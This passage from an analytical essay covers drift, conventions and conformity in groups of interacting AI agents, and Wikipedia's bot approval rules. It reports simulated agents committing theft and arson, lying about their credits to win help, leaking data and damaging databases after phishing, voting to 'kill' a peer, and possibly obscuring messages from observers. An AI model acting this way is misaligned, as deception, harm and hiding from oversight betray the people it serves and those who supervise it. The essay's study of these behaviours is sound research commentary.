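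Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a drift of this kind in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document that describes the model's tests and risks. When two copies of the model talked with no set task, they tended to move from greetings to the nature of consciousness, then to expressions of gratitude and spiritual themes. Anthropic had not deliberately trained the model to do this, so the drift was unforeseen. But it was repeatable, and anyone who had read several of the conversations could have guessed the theme of the next. Ko and Geiping's finding that long conversations drift towards habits typical of the models suggests that Claude isn't a special case.

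A more famous drift happened in 2017, during training rather than within one conversation. Facebook's researchers had two programs negotiate over a set of objects and rewarded each for the value of what it obtained. The reward did not depend on grammar, and when both programs learned at the same time, their messages turned into a compressed and repetitive version of English, as Exame's *Agentes de IA passam a se comunicar em 'língua própria'* (2026) describes it. To correct this, the researchers let only one program learn while its partner, trained on human negotiations, stayed fixed. The researchers' paper attributes the change to the reward, but some newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the programs down because they had invented a secret language.

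Conversations can also fail to stop. Shapira et al. (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory and access to a shared chat server for two weeks, while twenty researchers made requests or tried to mislead them. In one case, two agents got into a conversation that did not end by itself, much like the loop between the two holiday responders. But Moore's limit on sending the same reply twice would not reliably stop such agents, because a language model can word every reply differently. An agent instructed to be helpful may also treat each message as a request that deserves an answer.

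### Five towns with the same rules

With more agents and lasting memories, drift can affect what agents do as well as what they say. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) placed ten agents in each of five copies of a simulated town for 15 days. In four of the towns, all the agents used the same model, and the fifth town had a mixture of models. The towns had the same map, roles, rules, starting resources, news and weather.

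An agent must keep its energy above zero to stay alive, and recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more when the others vote to reward its work. Agents can also propose new laws, which pass if 70% of all agents vote for them. There are more than 120 tools, including commands to punch another agent, steal its credits or set fire to a building. The descriptions of these commands warn that the act is illegal or criminal.

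However, the instructions list punching and intimidation among the ways to raise an agent's influence, one of four needs it has to look after, before adding that physical violence is criminal. The "conflict mediator" agent's job is to create "productive conflict", and the "intel specialist" is told to "take what you can". The researchers wanted moral dilemmas, and the towns tested how models handle mixed instructions more than whether peaceful agents turn violent.

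On every turn, an agent's prompt includes its memories, summaries of past conversations and a list of relationships, some under the heading "Tensions", so a punch can affect the victim's behaviour for days.

The table combines the paper's survival figures with crime counts from Emergence AI's own announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. A crime here is a completed punch, theft or arson.

| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
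|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

In the Grok town, the first recorded fight spread quickly. One agent punched another, which punched back in the same minute. Just over an hour later, a third agent threatened the second and stole its credits, and the second threatened it in return. By the end of the day, five agents had broken the rules. The agents based on GPT-5-mini hardly fought, but they failed to do what they needed to survive.

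In the Claude town, agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. No agent punched another, stole or set fire to anything. But this town also had the most confirmed deception. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' claims against the record of credits and found 18 cases. In nearly all of them, an agent asked for help by claiming to have no credits when it had some. One such claim sent to five agents counts as five cases, so there were fewer than 18 separate lies. The researchers also prohibited deception, so the claim that the Claude-based agents kept the rules among themselves is true only for violence, theft and arson.

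The exact crime counts are less reliable than they look in the table. The company's announcement gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. One part of the paper lists 28 arsons for one agent, and another part lists 56 for the same agent. Press reports add smaller differences. For example, the headline of *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) gives 180 crimes for the Grok town. The contrast between no crimes and several hundred still holds, but conclusions that rest on a handful of acts are less certain.

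### Claude-based agents in mixed company

Emergence AI draws one such conclusion about the two Claude-based agents in the mixed town. It writes that agents that had been peaceful among themselves "adopted coercive tactics" in a mixed group, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

The paper's logs show something narrower. One of the two Claude-based agents, Lovely, committed no violations. The other, Kade, committed three in 4,122 actions, all on day 10 and all against Flora, an agent based on Gemini. Flora had burned down Kade's home and had also burned the town library twice. Kade threatened Flora once and then stole from it twice. (The threat doesn't even meet the paper's own definition of a crime.)

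Kade may have picked up a norm from its neighbours. Or it may already have been disposed to retaliate but had no occasion to in the Claude town, where nobody burned its home. A researcher could distinguish the two by placing a Claude-based agent in a violent town whose residents leave it alone. If it began to steal from agents that had done nothing to it, that would suggest it had learned a norm, but Kade's record contains no such theft.

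Other changes in the mixed town were larger and went in the opposite direction. The Grok-based agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed town. None of the confirmed lies in the mixed town came from Claude-based agents, although they had told many in their own town. Living with different agents evidently changes how an agent behaves, but it doesn't reliably make that behavior worse.

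The Grok figures have a weakness, because the mixed town had only three Grok-based agents, in three of the ten roles. The conflict mediator, which took part in the Grok town's first fight, was based on Gemini in the mixed town. A fairer comparison would use the same three roles in both towns. Akkil and colleagues make a similar comparison for the risk researcher, which committed violations in 0.07% of its actions as the Claude-based Kade and in 3.6% when based on Grok. This suggests the model matters independently of the role, but the Grok-based version also had Grok-based neighbours, which may have affected its behaviour.

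The paper suggests that crime in the mixed town may have levelled off because the agents developed some restraint. The deaths of seven of the ten agents would be a simpler explanation, since the company's announcement says crime levelled off when they died. Two Gemini-based agents had committed 91% of the violations. If they or their usual targets were among the dead, crime would have fallen without any change in norms.

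### What one run can show

Language models choose words partly at random, so the same town could turn out differently on a second run. Two of the four single-model towns died out. If every town had a 50% chance of dying out, whatever its model, exactly two of four would die out 37.5% of the time, more often than any other number. Nobody could tell from one run of each town whether Grok and GPT-5-mini were bad at running towns or merely unlucky.

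Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times. They report that the numbers varied but each town's broad behaviour stayed the same, and they publish one representative run per town. They don't give the number of runs or the results of the others, which are in some ways the more valuable evidence. If each single-model town were run three times, the probability that each town's runs would all end the same way would be 1 in 256 under the coin-toss assumption.

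The number of runs also limits how precisely anyone can estimate the risk. The table covers the case where every run of a town ends in collapse, and gives the lowest true chance of collapse at which this would happen at least 5% of the time.

| Runs, all ending in collapse | Lowest plausible chance of collapse |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |

Broad consistency across runs is also weak evidence that particular events would recur. Several mixed towns might all have had moderate violence and fragile government even if no Claude-based agent stole anything in most of them. The claim about learned norms depends heavily on whether Kade's thefts happened in one run or in every run.

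If the broad results do repeat, they are evidence that these systems are predictable. People could not have known how the Grok town would end by reading its rules, but after several runs they could forecast the next one fairly well, just as readers of several Claude conversations could guess the theme of another. Akkil and colleagues also argue that early signs could forecast how a town will end, because the towns had clearly diverged within the first week. This is a weak test for two of the five towns, Grok and GPT-5-mini, because all their agents had died by then and there was little left to forecast.

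The models were not closely matched. The researchers chose versions that kept costs down, and the Grok model's identifier shows that it was a "non-reasoning" version, which answers without first working through a problem in writing. A more careful version might have kept its agents alive longer. The paper cautions against using the results to rank models, and the company says it isn't making causal claims about them.

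Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the subject. According to Tech Monitor, it builds autonomous agents and the systems that coordinate them for businesses. Its announcement ends by arguing that autonomous AI needs formally verified safety systems, and dramatic failures help support that argument. The company has released its prompts, settings and logs, so an independent group could rerun the towns often enough to check the results while the same models remain available.

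### The second set of towns

In September 2026 the company published a larger experiment, Emergence World 2, which used newer models and ran each town for 16 days. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, counts seven towns, while La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* counts eight. The counts probably differ because seven towns had one model each and the eighth had a mixture. The study had not gone through peer review by late September, according to Exame.

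This time the researchers also attacked the towns, sending the agents false news that lawmakers were about to close their world and testing them with phishing (deceptive messages meant to obtain information or access). 24tv.ua's *Чат-боти створили власну мову й приховують свої розмови від спостерігачів* reports that in the phishing test a group of ten agents gave away information, transferred money, damaged databases and drew in other agents. The episode ended with the burning of the simulated central bank. In another case, Barkley reports, agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" one of their number. These results show how a bad instruction can spread from one agent to others, but they are poor evidence of what the agents would have done undisturbed.

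Most press coverage was about language. The agents developed phrases that nobody had given them, and La Nación lists several with their meanings.

| Phrase | Town | Meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ledger remembers who" | Mistral | The record shows who did what | Almost 5,000 |
| "cold read" | Mixed | An independent check to settle a dispute | 1,472 |
| "name-first" | Claude | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it | 1,065 |
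| "clean null" | GPT | The confirmed absence of a signal, used as evidence | 863 |

The researchers also measured the share of messages they could not understand. It reached about 55% in the Gemini town, 50% in the GPT town, over 40% in the Claude town and about 20% in the DeepSeek town. In the Qwen and Mistral towns, it nearly always stayed below 5%.

Agents can therefore share phrases without their messages becoming unreadable. The most repeated phrase in the table comes from the Mistral town, where the researchers understood almost everything. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) rejects the idea of a secret language, but agrees with the company that people can see messages without understanding them. All the phrases in the table use ordinary English words, and a newcomer could learn "cold read" from a one-sentence explanation, as new employees learn office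 jargon.

Satya Nitta, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, sees clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent. Drift would explain much of the same evidence even if the agents had no such aim. According to a Bulgarian news report, *Нова притеснителна симулация*, the GPT-based agents dropped grammar and shortened their messages, while the Gemini-based agents became wordy and used a lot of jargon. If each town's prompts fill up with its own earlier messages, a mild preference for short or ornate sentences could grow into an extreme one, as the preference for philosophy did in the example. The models also had to take in a lot of text. According to the report, the agents made more than 850,000 calls to their models and processed nearly 50 billion *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. That is close to 59,000 tokens per call, while the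 conversation averaged about nine words per call.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the agents are hiding something, their messages should be harder to follow when they have reason to believe that people are reading. If the cause is drift, being observed should make little difference, and people who have read the conversation from the first day should understand far more than people who read only the last day. The 55% figure doesn't show which explanation is right, because it depends on how much of the history the researchers had in mind when they judged each message.

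One result from the first experiment did recur, and readers of that study could have predicted it. The Grok town again failed first, on the fourth day, when its agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate. This was not an exact repeat, because the model was a newer one, Grok 4.3. The same company also built both sets of towns, and the agents' need for energy and credits may make early collapse likely for any model that is slow to cooperate.

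## Large populations of conversational agents

In a simulated town, agents do so many different things that it's hard to tell why a phrase caught on or a fight began. Other researchers have limited agents to choosing a word or a letter, so they can repeat an experiment many times and change one feature at a time. They mostly study *conventions*, choices that members of a population share because others make the same choice, not because that choice is better. Driving on the left is a convention, since driving on the right works just as well if everyone does it.

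### The naming game

The *naming game* is a standard model of how a convention can form without a leader. Each agent keeps a list of words for the same object. Two agents meet at random, and one says a word from its list. If the listener already has that word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds the word to its list. The table shows one possible game between three agents.

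| Meeting | Word | A's list | B's list | C's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Q | M | M |
| A speaks to B | Q | Q | M, Q | M |
| B speaks to C | M | Q | M | M |
| B speaks to A | M | Q, M | M | M |
| C speaks to A | M | M | M | M |

All three agents end up with M, although each met only one partner at a time. In the second meeting, B had two words to choose from. If it had said Q, C would have added Q to its list, and the group might have settled on Q. The rules make agreement likely, but which word the group agrees on depends on chance.

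In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, later published in Science Advances), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play a version of this game. In the main experiment, 24 agents running the same model met in random pairs. The two agents in a pair each chose one of ten letters at the same time. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent's prompt listed both players' choices and the points from its last five meetings. It described a two-player game and never mentioned a larger group, so no agent had a reason to aim for general agreement.

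The groups still settled on one letter. With three of the four models, they did so within 15 population rounds, each with as many meetings as there are agents. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

### A preference that no agent showed on its own

Some letters won more often than others over many runs, though equally good letters should win about equally often. With the full alphabet, the groups always settled on "A" because single agents overwhelmingly chose it on their first move. But some letters also won more often than expected when single agents had shown no preference for them.

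The clearest test used only Q and M. The researchers recorded thousands of first choices by agents with no history, then ran 40 games with each model.

| Model | First choices that were M | Games that ended on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

The agents' first choices were statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses. The Llama 3 agents initially leaned slightly towards Q, yet their groups always chose M. The evidence for Claude is much weaker, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

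Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the preference for M through the first few moves of Llama 3.1 agents. An agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. When an agent with Q met an agent with M, they therefore usually traded letters, which left the number of agents with each letter unchanged. In the second meeting, the agents still chose M about half the time.

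The difference appeared in the third meeting. Among agents that had failed twice, the next choice depended on the order of the letters they had played. Agents that had played Q and then M chose M 55% of the time, while those that had played M and then Q chose it 85% of the time. If the model treated the letters alike, swapping them throughout the history would also swap their probabilities, so the second figure should have been 45%. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, agents chose M 56% of the time. Later meetings reinforced M because agents encountered it more often in successful matches.

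It is therefore slightly misleading to say that the members lack this bias. They lack it when they have no history, but someone could have found it in a single agent, without running a group, by giving it an invented record of two failed meetings. In practice, it is hard to know which histories to try, and testing only first choices would miss the bias.

### How many dissenters overturn a convention

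To test how firmly groups held their conventions, the researchers started with groups that had already agreed on a letter and added *committed* agents, which always used the other letter. They looked for the smallest number of these agents that would change the whole group's choice.

| Model | Group size | Needed to replace M with Q | Needed to replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
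| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

Groups more easily gave up the letter they were initially less likely to choose, except with Claude, though its preference for M was doubtful. Llama 3.1 groups that started with complete agreement on Q switched to M without any committed agents. A convention may therefore be temporary even if everyone follows it.

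Laboratory experiments with people have supported a threshold of about 25%, and theoretical models have given values from 10% to 40%. The language models produced a wider range, so no single figure applies to agents in general. The Llama 3 figures are hard to compare with the rest because the researchers used a larger group, gave the agents a shorter memory and ran each test only three times.

### Whether the models already knew the game

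Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions arose spontaneously. One of their objections is that the result follows trivially from the rules, because the researchers' code trims an agent's list to the word it last matched on, which makes further matches on that word more likely.

Their main objection is that language models were trained on the research on such games and may simply reproduce its results. They showed 14 models the game's instructions and asked what the game resembled, what to do after a match, and how play would end. Most models identified the game as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, and many also predicted that play would converge.

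In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that the models' answers described a game between two players. When they asked models directly whether the opponent was one player or a population, the models always said one player. The recommended strategy would also work badly in a group. If one pair settles on Q and another on M, and all four agents stick to their successful letters, the group never agrees. The agents must have adapted to new partners instead.

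The reply is convincing about the choice of letter. Knowing that coordination games usually converge gives an agent no reason to prefer M, and the trimming rule treats all letters alike. Neither objection explains 40 wins out of 40, or why Llama 3.1 groups abandoned an established convention. I find the reply less convincing about why agents agree at all, because a general habit of matching one's partner could well come from training data, and the experiments can't distinguish such a habit from reasoning about the game.

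If the experiments are supposed to show how human conventions form, it matters a great deal whether the agents' training data included discussions of the answer. It matters less for forecasting what a group of agents will do, because a habit learned from the training data is as useful for that purpose as any other habit.

### A thousand agents and two letters

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024; later version in *Science Advances*, August 2026) used an even simpler experiment in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, with no points and no memory. Half the agents in a group start with the letter *k* and half with *z*. The program picks one agent at a time, shows it a list of all the others with their letters, and asks which letter it wants to support. The prompt doesn't tell the agent to follow the majority or seek agreement.

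Most of the ten models tended to follow the majority anyway. If *m* is the share of agents with *k* minus the share with *z*, the probability that an agent chooses *k* is approximately

½ × (tanh(β*m*) + 1).

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the *majority force*, measures how strongly the others' choices affect an agent. The table shows what happens when 60% of the others have *k*, so that *m* is 0.2.

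| β | Chance of choosing *k* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 77% |

Near an even split, β is the loop gain, so one letter's lead shrinks if β is below 1 and grows if β is above 1. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others.

Complete agreement requires a stronger majority force. Even when every other agent has *k*, an agent still chooses *z* with probability 1/(e^(2β) + 1). Multiplying this by the number of agents, *N*, gives the average number of dissenters, which is about one when β is half the natural logarithm of *N*. At that point, β is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. Below this value, full agreement is rare, and the expected wait for it grows exponentially with the size of the group.

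The majority force also weakened in larger groups for most models. There was no comparable decline when the models only counted items in lists, so the longer lists that come with larger groups don't seem to be the whole explanation. Comparing the measured force with the force a group needs to agree gives an estimate of the largest group that could do so.

| Model | Estimated limit |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 agents |
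| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest group tested |

More capable models generally had higher limits, though GPT-4o's was far below that of the older GPT-4 Turbo. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so their limits are weak evidence about current ones. Evidence for the largest groups is also limited, since the time 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree comes from a single run.

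These are limits on unanimity, a demanding standard. At Llama's limit of 30 agents, β is about 1.7, and the formula implies that roughly 96% of the agents hold the same letter at a typical moment, which would count as agreement for many purposes.

In the experiment, the researchers' program split groups, although the press release, AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, describes groups above the limit as starting to split into two factions. If a group had not reached unanimity after each agent had updated about ten times, the program divided it by letter and restarted with the smaller groups. The program divided a group of 150 Llama agents this way, and one of the resulting groups, with 25 members, quickly agreed.

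The press release's comparison with people is also weak. The release compares the agents' limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 150 to 200 relationships without formal rules. Öz notes in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (2026) that people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents only saw a list of choices. De Marzo told her that the results show "a basic ingredient" of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

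Anyone who knows β and the size of the group can forecast whether it will agree and roughly how long that will take. The letter it will agree on is unpredictable because the researchers started every group evenly divided and randomly swapped the two letters' roles at each step, which cancelled any preference for a letter. When they used the words "yes" and "no" instead, the models strongly preferred "yes", and swapping the roles was no longer enough to cancel that preference.

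### Whether larger groups are easier to predict

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), the naming-game researchers and a fourth colleague tested how the number of agents affects which word a group chooses. They used four models and eleven pairs of words with social meanings, such as "man" and "woman". As before, each agent remembered its last five meetings, and all agents in a group used the same model.

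Running a language model for every move would have been far too expensive in large groups. But an agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five meetings can have only 1,365 different histories, including the empty one. The researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word after each history and stored the results in a table. A simulated agent then looked up its history and drew a word using the stored probabilities. The researchers checked that these simulations closely matched groups that used the models directly. According to Quadir, who wrote the university's summary, the groups ranged from two agents to a million.

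Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. The result also depended on the model. Single agents of all four models were about equally likely to choose "her" or "his", but groups that used Qwen or Phi settled on "her" and groups that used GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his".

Among groups that reached agreement, larger ones were more likely to settle on the favoured word, in every combination of model and word pair. The table shows one example, GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African". Single agents had no clear preference between the two words.

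| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (to three figures) |

Small groups are unpredictable because a few early choices can decide the result. If a word happens to come up in the first two or three meetings, it soon fills most of the agents' memories. In a large group, luck in one pair hardly affects the rest, so the model's slight preference has time to affect the result. A simple majority vote works similarly. If each voter independently chooses "African" with a probability of 55%, it wins the majority 57% of the time with three voters, 84% with 101, and more than 99.9% with 1,001. Unlike these voters, the agents influence one another, but they all share the same slight preference, and early luck is less likely to outweigh it in a larger group.

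The group size at which the result became certain was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Testing a group of 100 therefore does not reliably show how a group of 10,000 would behave.

Llama groups above a certain size kept using both words instead of agreeing on one when they chose between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". So the forecast that a large group will settle on its favoured word applies only to groups that reach agreement.

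For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replaced the individual agents with equations. If *x*ₖ is the share of agents with history *k*, it changes over time according to

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The first term covers agents that leave history *k* when they meet another agent. In the sum, *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ is how often an agent with history *i* meets one with history *j*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that the first then has history *k*. The equations contain no randomness, so the same start always leads to the same result. They also explain why the Llama groups failed to agree on "less" or "more". Neither agreement was stable, so any small disturbance grew.

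Larger groups are easier to predict only for someone who knows which word the model favours in a group, which can differ from the word single agents prefer. Llama agents with no history preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A forecast based on single agents would be right fairly often for very small groups and almost never for large ones.

These results do not necessarily contradict those of De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, who found that large groups have more trouble agreeing. Their agents read a list of everyone's choices, which gets longer as the group grows, while an agent in the naming game sees five past meetings regardless of the group's size. Their study also mainly measured whether groups become unanimous, and the naming game study measured which word groups choose. What each agent can see may well matter more than the number of agents,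 though no experiment has compared the two arrangements with the same models and words.

Flint and colleagues also tested a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. Certainty grew in the same way, but this version cost much more to run, so they could test only a limited range of group sizes. They did not test groups that mixed models, or networks in which agents interact with only certain others.

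### When the starting majority decides

The agents in the naming game began with empty memories. For some models and word pairs, the equations have two stable outcomes, one for each word. A large group that starts with empty memories reaches the favoured word, but one that starts out agreeing on the other word could keep using it.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied how much the start matters when agents choose between real opinions. They used the earlier method, in which each agent sees everyone else's current choice, with nine models and about 100 pairs of opinions. This time they kept the models' preferences instead of cancelling them. The formula becomes

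½ × (tanh(β(*m* + *h*)) + 1),

where *h* is the model's bias towards one opinion. If *h* is 0.2, an agent that sees an even split behaves like an unbiased agent that sees a 60 to 40 majority.

In one test, 50 agents that used Google's Gemma 3 chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When the agents started evenly split, they consistently settled on self-identification. When 70% started with biological sex classification, some groups still switched to self-identification, while others adopted the majority opinion. When 90% did, nearly all groups adopted it. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma 3 groups always settled on renewable energy, regardless of the starting split. On the first choice, groups that used a small Llama model always returned to self-identification.

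A group can stay with an opinion its members would otherwise reject only if the bias is small compared with the pull of the majority. The formula gives the exact limit on the bias, which is about 0.27 when β is 2 and about 0.43 when β is 3. The bias was below this limit for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma, about 60% with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. When the researchers started groups with 95% of the agents holding the disfavoured opinion, the limit correctly separated the pairs where the group kept that opinion from those where it didn't.

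Outside pressure could also have a lasting effect on a group. The researchers added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification to a group of 50 ordinary Gemma agents. They removed the added agents once the ordinary ones had changed their opinion, and the group kept its new opinion. No agent remembered the added agents, but each could see that the others now held that opinion. On renewable energy, even 225 agents with a fixed opinion changed the group only while they were present.

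According to the study's abstract, "small numbers of adversarial agents" can shift a population permanently. In this example, however, they made up about 41% of the enlarged group, which is not a small share. Smaller groups may sometimes be enough, since the tipping point varies with the model and the opinions, but the example mainly shows that a large temporary presence can have a lasting effect.

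The researchers also use "collective misalignment" more narrowly than the phrase suggests, to mean that a group ends up opposing the opinion it would have reached from an even start. Flint and colleagues likewise use it for a mismatch between single agents and groups, and say that it doesn't directly correspond to a conflict with human values. Neither use of the term requires deciding which opinion is right.

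Another experiment by some of the same researchers did use questions with correct answers. According to *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), models that always judged the length of lines correctly when asked alone began to give wrong answers when told in the prompt that other participants had given them. They conformed more when those participants were described as scientists or judges than as children or chatbots. Agreement among such agents is therefore poor evidence that their answer is correct.

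Knowing the model and the number of agents isn't always enough to forecast the outcome. A forecaster may also need to know how opinions are divided now, which can depend on agents that have since left. A small change in the initial majority usually makes no difference, so this isn't sensitive dependence. Such a change matters only near the tipping point, where two groups that start out almost the same can settle on opposite opinions.

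### Moltbook

Moltbook, a message board for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is much closer to ordinary use than these experiments are. Its agents can write about anything and have different owners, instructions and possibly models. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues cite research that found Moltbook has complex structures and statistical patterns typical of human social networks.

Such patterns are weak evidence that agents influence one another. If a few posts receive most of the replies, agents may have replied to them because other agents did, or the site may have shown those posts first and each agent replied to whatever was at the top. Many agents might also write about the same subject because they use the same model or have similar instructions. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could randomly hide some posts from some agents and compare what the agents write afterwards.

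The number of registered accounts is no better as a measure of interaction. One person can register many accounts, and an account may never post or may post text its owner wrote. There could therefore be far fewer independent participants than accounts, and the count doesn't show how many accounts read one another's posts.

People also appear to have started many of Moltbook's best-known episodes. An owner can tell an agent to found a religion or complain about humans, and the resulting post will look the same as one the agent wrote unprompted. This undermines the claim that the idea arose from interaction between agents, but it doesn't settle how the idea spread. If one owner planted a phrase and thousands of agents adopted it from one another, its popularity could still be emergent, which it wouldn't be if thousands of owners had asked for the phrase. The naming-game experiments avoid this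 problem because the researchers know every prompt and every message.

Unplanned communication can also arise without outside users. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents being tested the previous month had exchanged messages that nobody had planned for.

### What carries over from simple bots

The naming-game agents are more like simple bots than they seem. The researchers stored a model's choices in a table and used it to simulate agents, each a program with 1,365 fixed rules and a random draw. These programs didn't learn or use language, but groups of them behaved much like groups of language models. Agents therefore don't need to be able to converse to form these conventions, although conversation may add effects that the experiments leave out.

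Conversational agents show several of the same regularities as simpler systems. Loop gain matters for the letter *k* as it did for the booksellers' prices. Two rules can together produce a result that isn't apparent from the first move of either. What each participant reads also matters a lot, as it did for the identical bots that shared a signal.

Bots with fixed rules, however, don't form conventions of this kind. Mathbot and FrescoBot were like two sets of committed agents with different letters, and Wikipedia's redirect bots ended up with the same text only because they all followed an article's current title. Conversational agents change their choices in response to one another, which helps them avoid endless reverts but also allows a group to adopt a mistake.

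The strongest claim about predictability, that large groups almost always choose the same word, probably depends on the agents sharing a model. When they do, every agent has the same slight preference, so adding agents strengthens its effect. A group that was half Qwen and half GPT-4o would contain agents with opposite tendencies on "her" and "his". It might settle on the word with the stronger pull or keep using both, or the outcome might depend on early luck even in a large group. The findings about β probably also depend on a shared model, because the researchers measured β separately for each one.

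Agents on a public message board may use many different models, and their owners may replace those models at any time. A forecast of the agents' behaviour would need to account for the mix of models as well as the number of agents. There is more reason to expect predictable behaviour when one company runs thousands of copies of the same model. But those copies would also share any hidden preference, and the company might not discover it by testing even a hundred of them.

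## Rules that keep interacting bots in order

People who can't predict what a group of bots will do can still limit the damage by choosing which bots to admit, watching them, and stopping them when something goes wrong. The English Wikipedia has had a committee for approving bots, in some form, since 2004, so its rules have been tested for many years.

### How Wikipedia admits and stops a bot

A bot's owner first asks permission for one specific task. The owner explains what the bot will change, when it will run and how fast, and should show that other editors want the work done. A bot with permission to fix redirects normally needs new permission to remove images. Addbot's removal of language links was the 32nd task its owner had applied for.

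The Bot Approvals Group, whose volunteers include programmers and non-programmers, reviews the request, and anyone else can comment. A member usually approves a short trial, during which the owner checks the bot's edits and repairs its mistakes. If the trial goes well, the group approves the task. Approval doesn't entitle the owner to cause harm with the bot, and Wikipedia's bot policy makes this point by quoting an editor who compares approval to a driving licence.

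Once the bot is running, its user page must identify the owner, who has to answer complaints and repair any damage. Every edit needs an informative summary. The usual speed limit is 20 edits a minute. In the first study's period, most bots had to wait ten seconds between edits, which limited them to six a minute. Editors can put a marker on a page to keep bots away, but it works only on bots programmed to look for it. Many bots have a stop button. If that fails, any administrator can block the account, and the English edition had about 1,250 administrators in 2017.

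| Rule | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Request for one defined task | Tasks that plainly contradict each other | Tasks that clash only in the details of the code |
| Supervised trial | Bugs on common kinds of page | Bugs on rare pages, and bots that visit later |
| Owner who must respond | Problems that someone reports | Problems that nobody notices |
| Edit summaries | Bots working outside their task | Bugs, because the summary describes the intended edit |
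| Speed limit | Damage too fast for people to review | Slow conflicts |
| Page opt-out | A known problem on one page | The same problem on other pages |
| Blocking | Obvious harm from any cause | Harm that looks like routine work |

A reviewer would have had little reason to reject the bots in the documented fights. Cyberbot II had a useful task, and its bug appeared only on some pages. RussBot and Cydebot clashed because an administrator overlooked one redirect, which no operator could have mentioned in a request for approval. The rules that apply after approval worked in both cases, because people complained about Cyberbot II and RussBot's owner was watching it.

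None of these rules stopped the conflict between Mathbot and FrescoBot for two and a half years. FrescoBot returned only every month or two, so a short trial could easily have ended between visits. Both bots' summaries could have been accurate, and neither bot was editing the lists quickly. Wikipedia also hides approved bots' edits from its list of recent changes unless a reader asks to see them. This keeps routine edits from burying other changes, but it also means fewer people see a slow conflict between approved bots.

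Under the current policy, bots should not normally make edits that change only a page's code and make no difference to readers. The same rule covers undoing such an edit, and people should contact the bot's owner instead. Under this rule, neither bot should have kept rewriting the links, and people could have known that without comparing the bots' programs.

Other rules prevent whole classes of conflict. Unsupervised bots generally may not correct spelling, because the right correction depends on context, so two spelling bots with different dictionaries should never come into conflict. Bots that maintain language links must now add them on Wikidata where possible, and may remove a link from an English article only if Wikidata already has it.

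### Whether bot owners need more coordination

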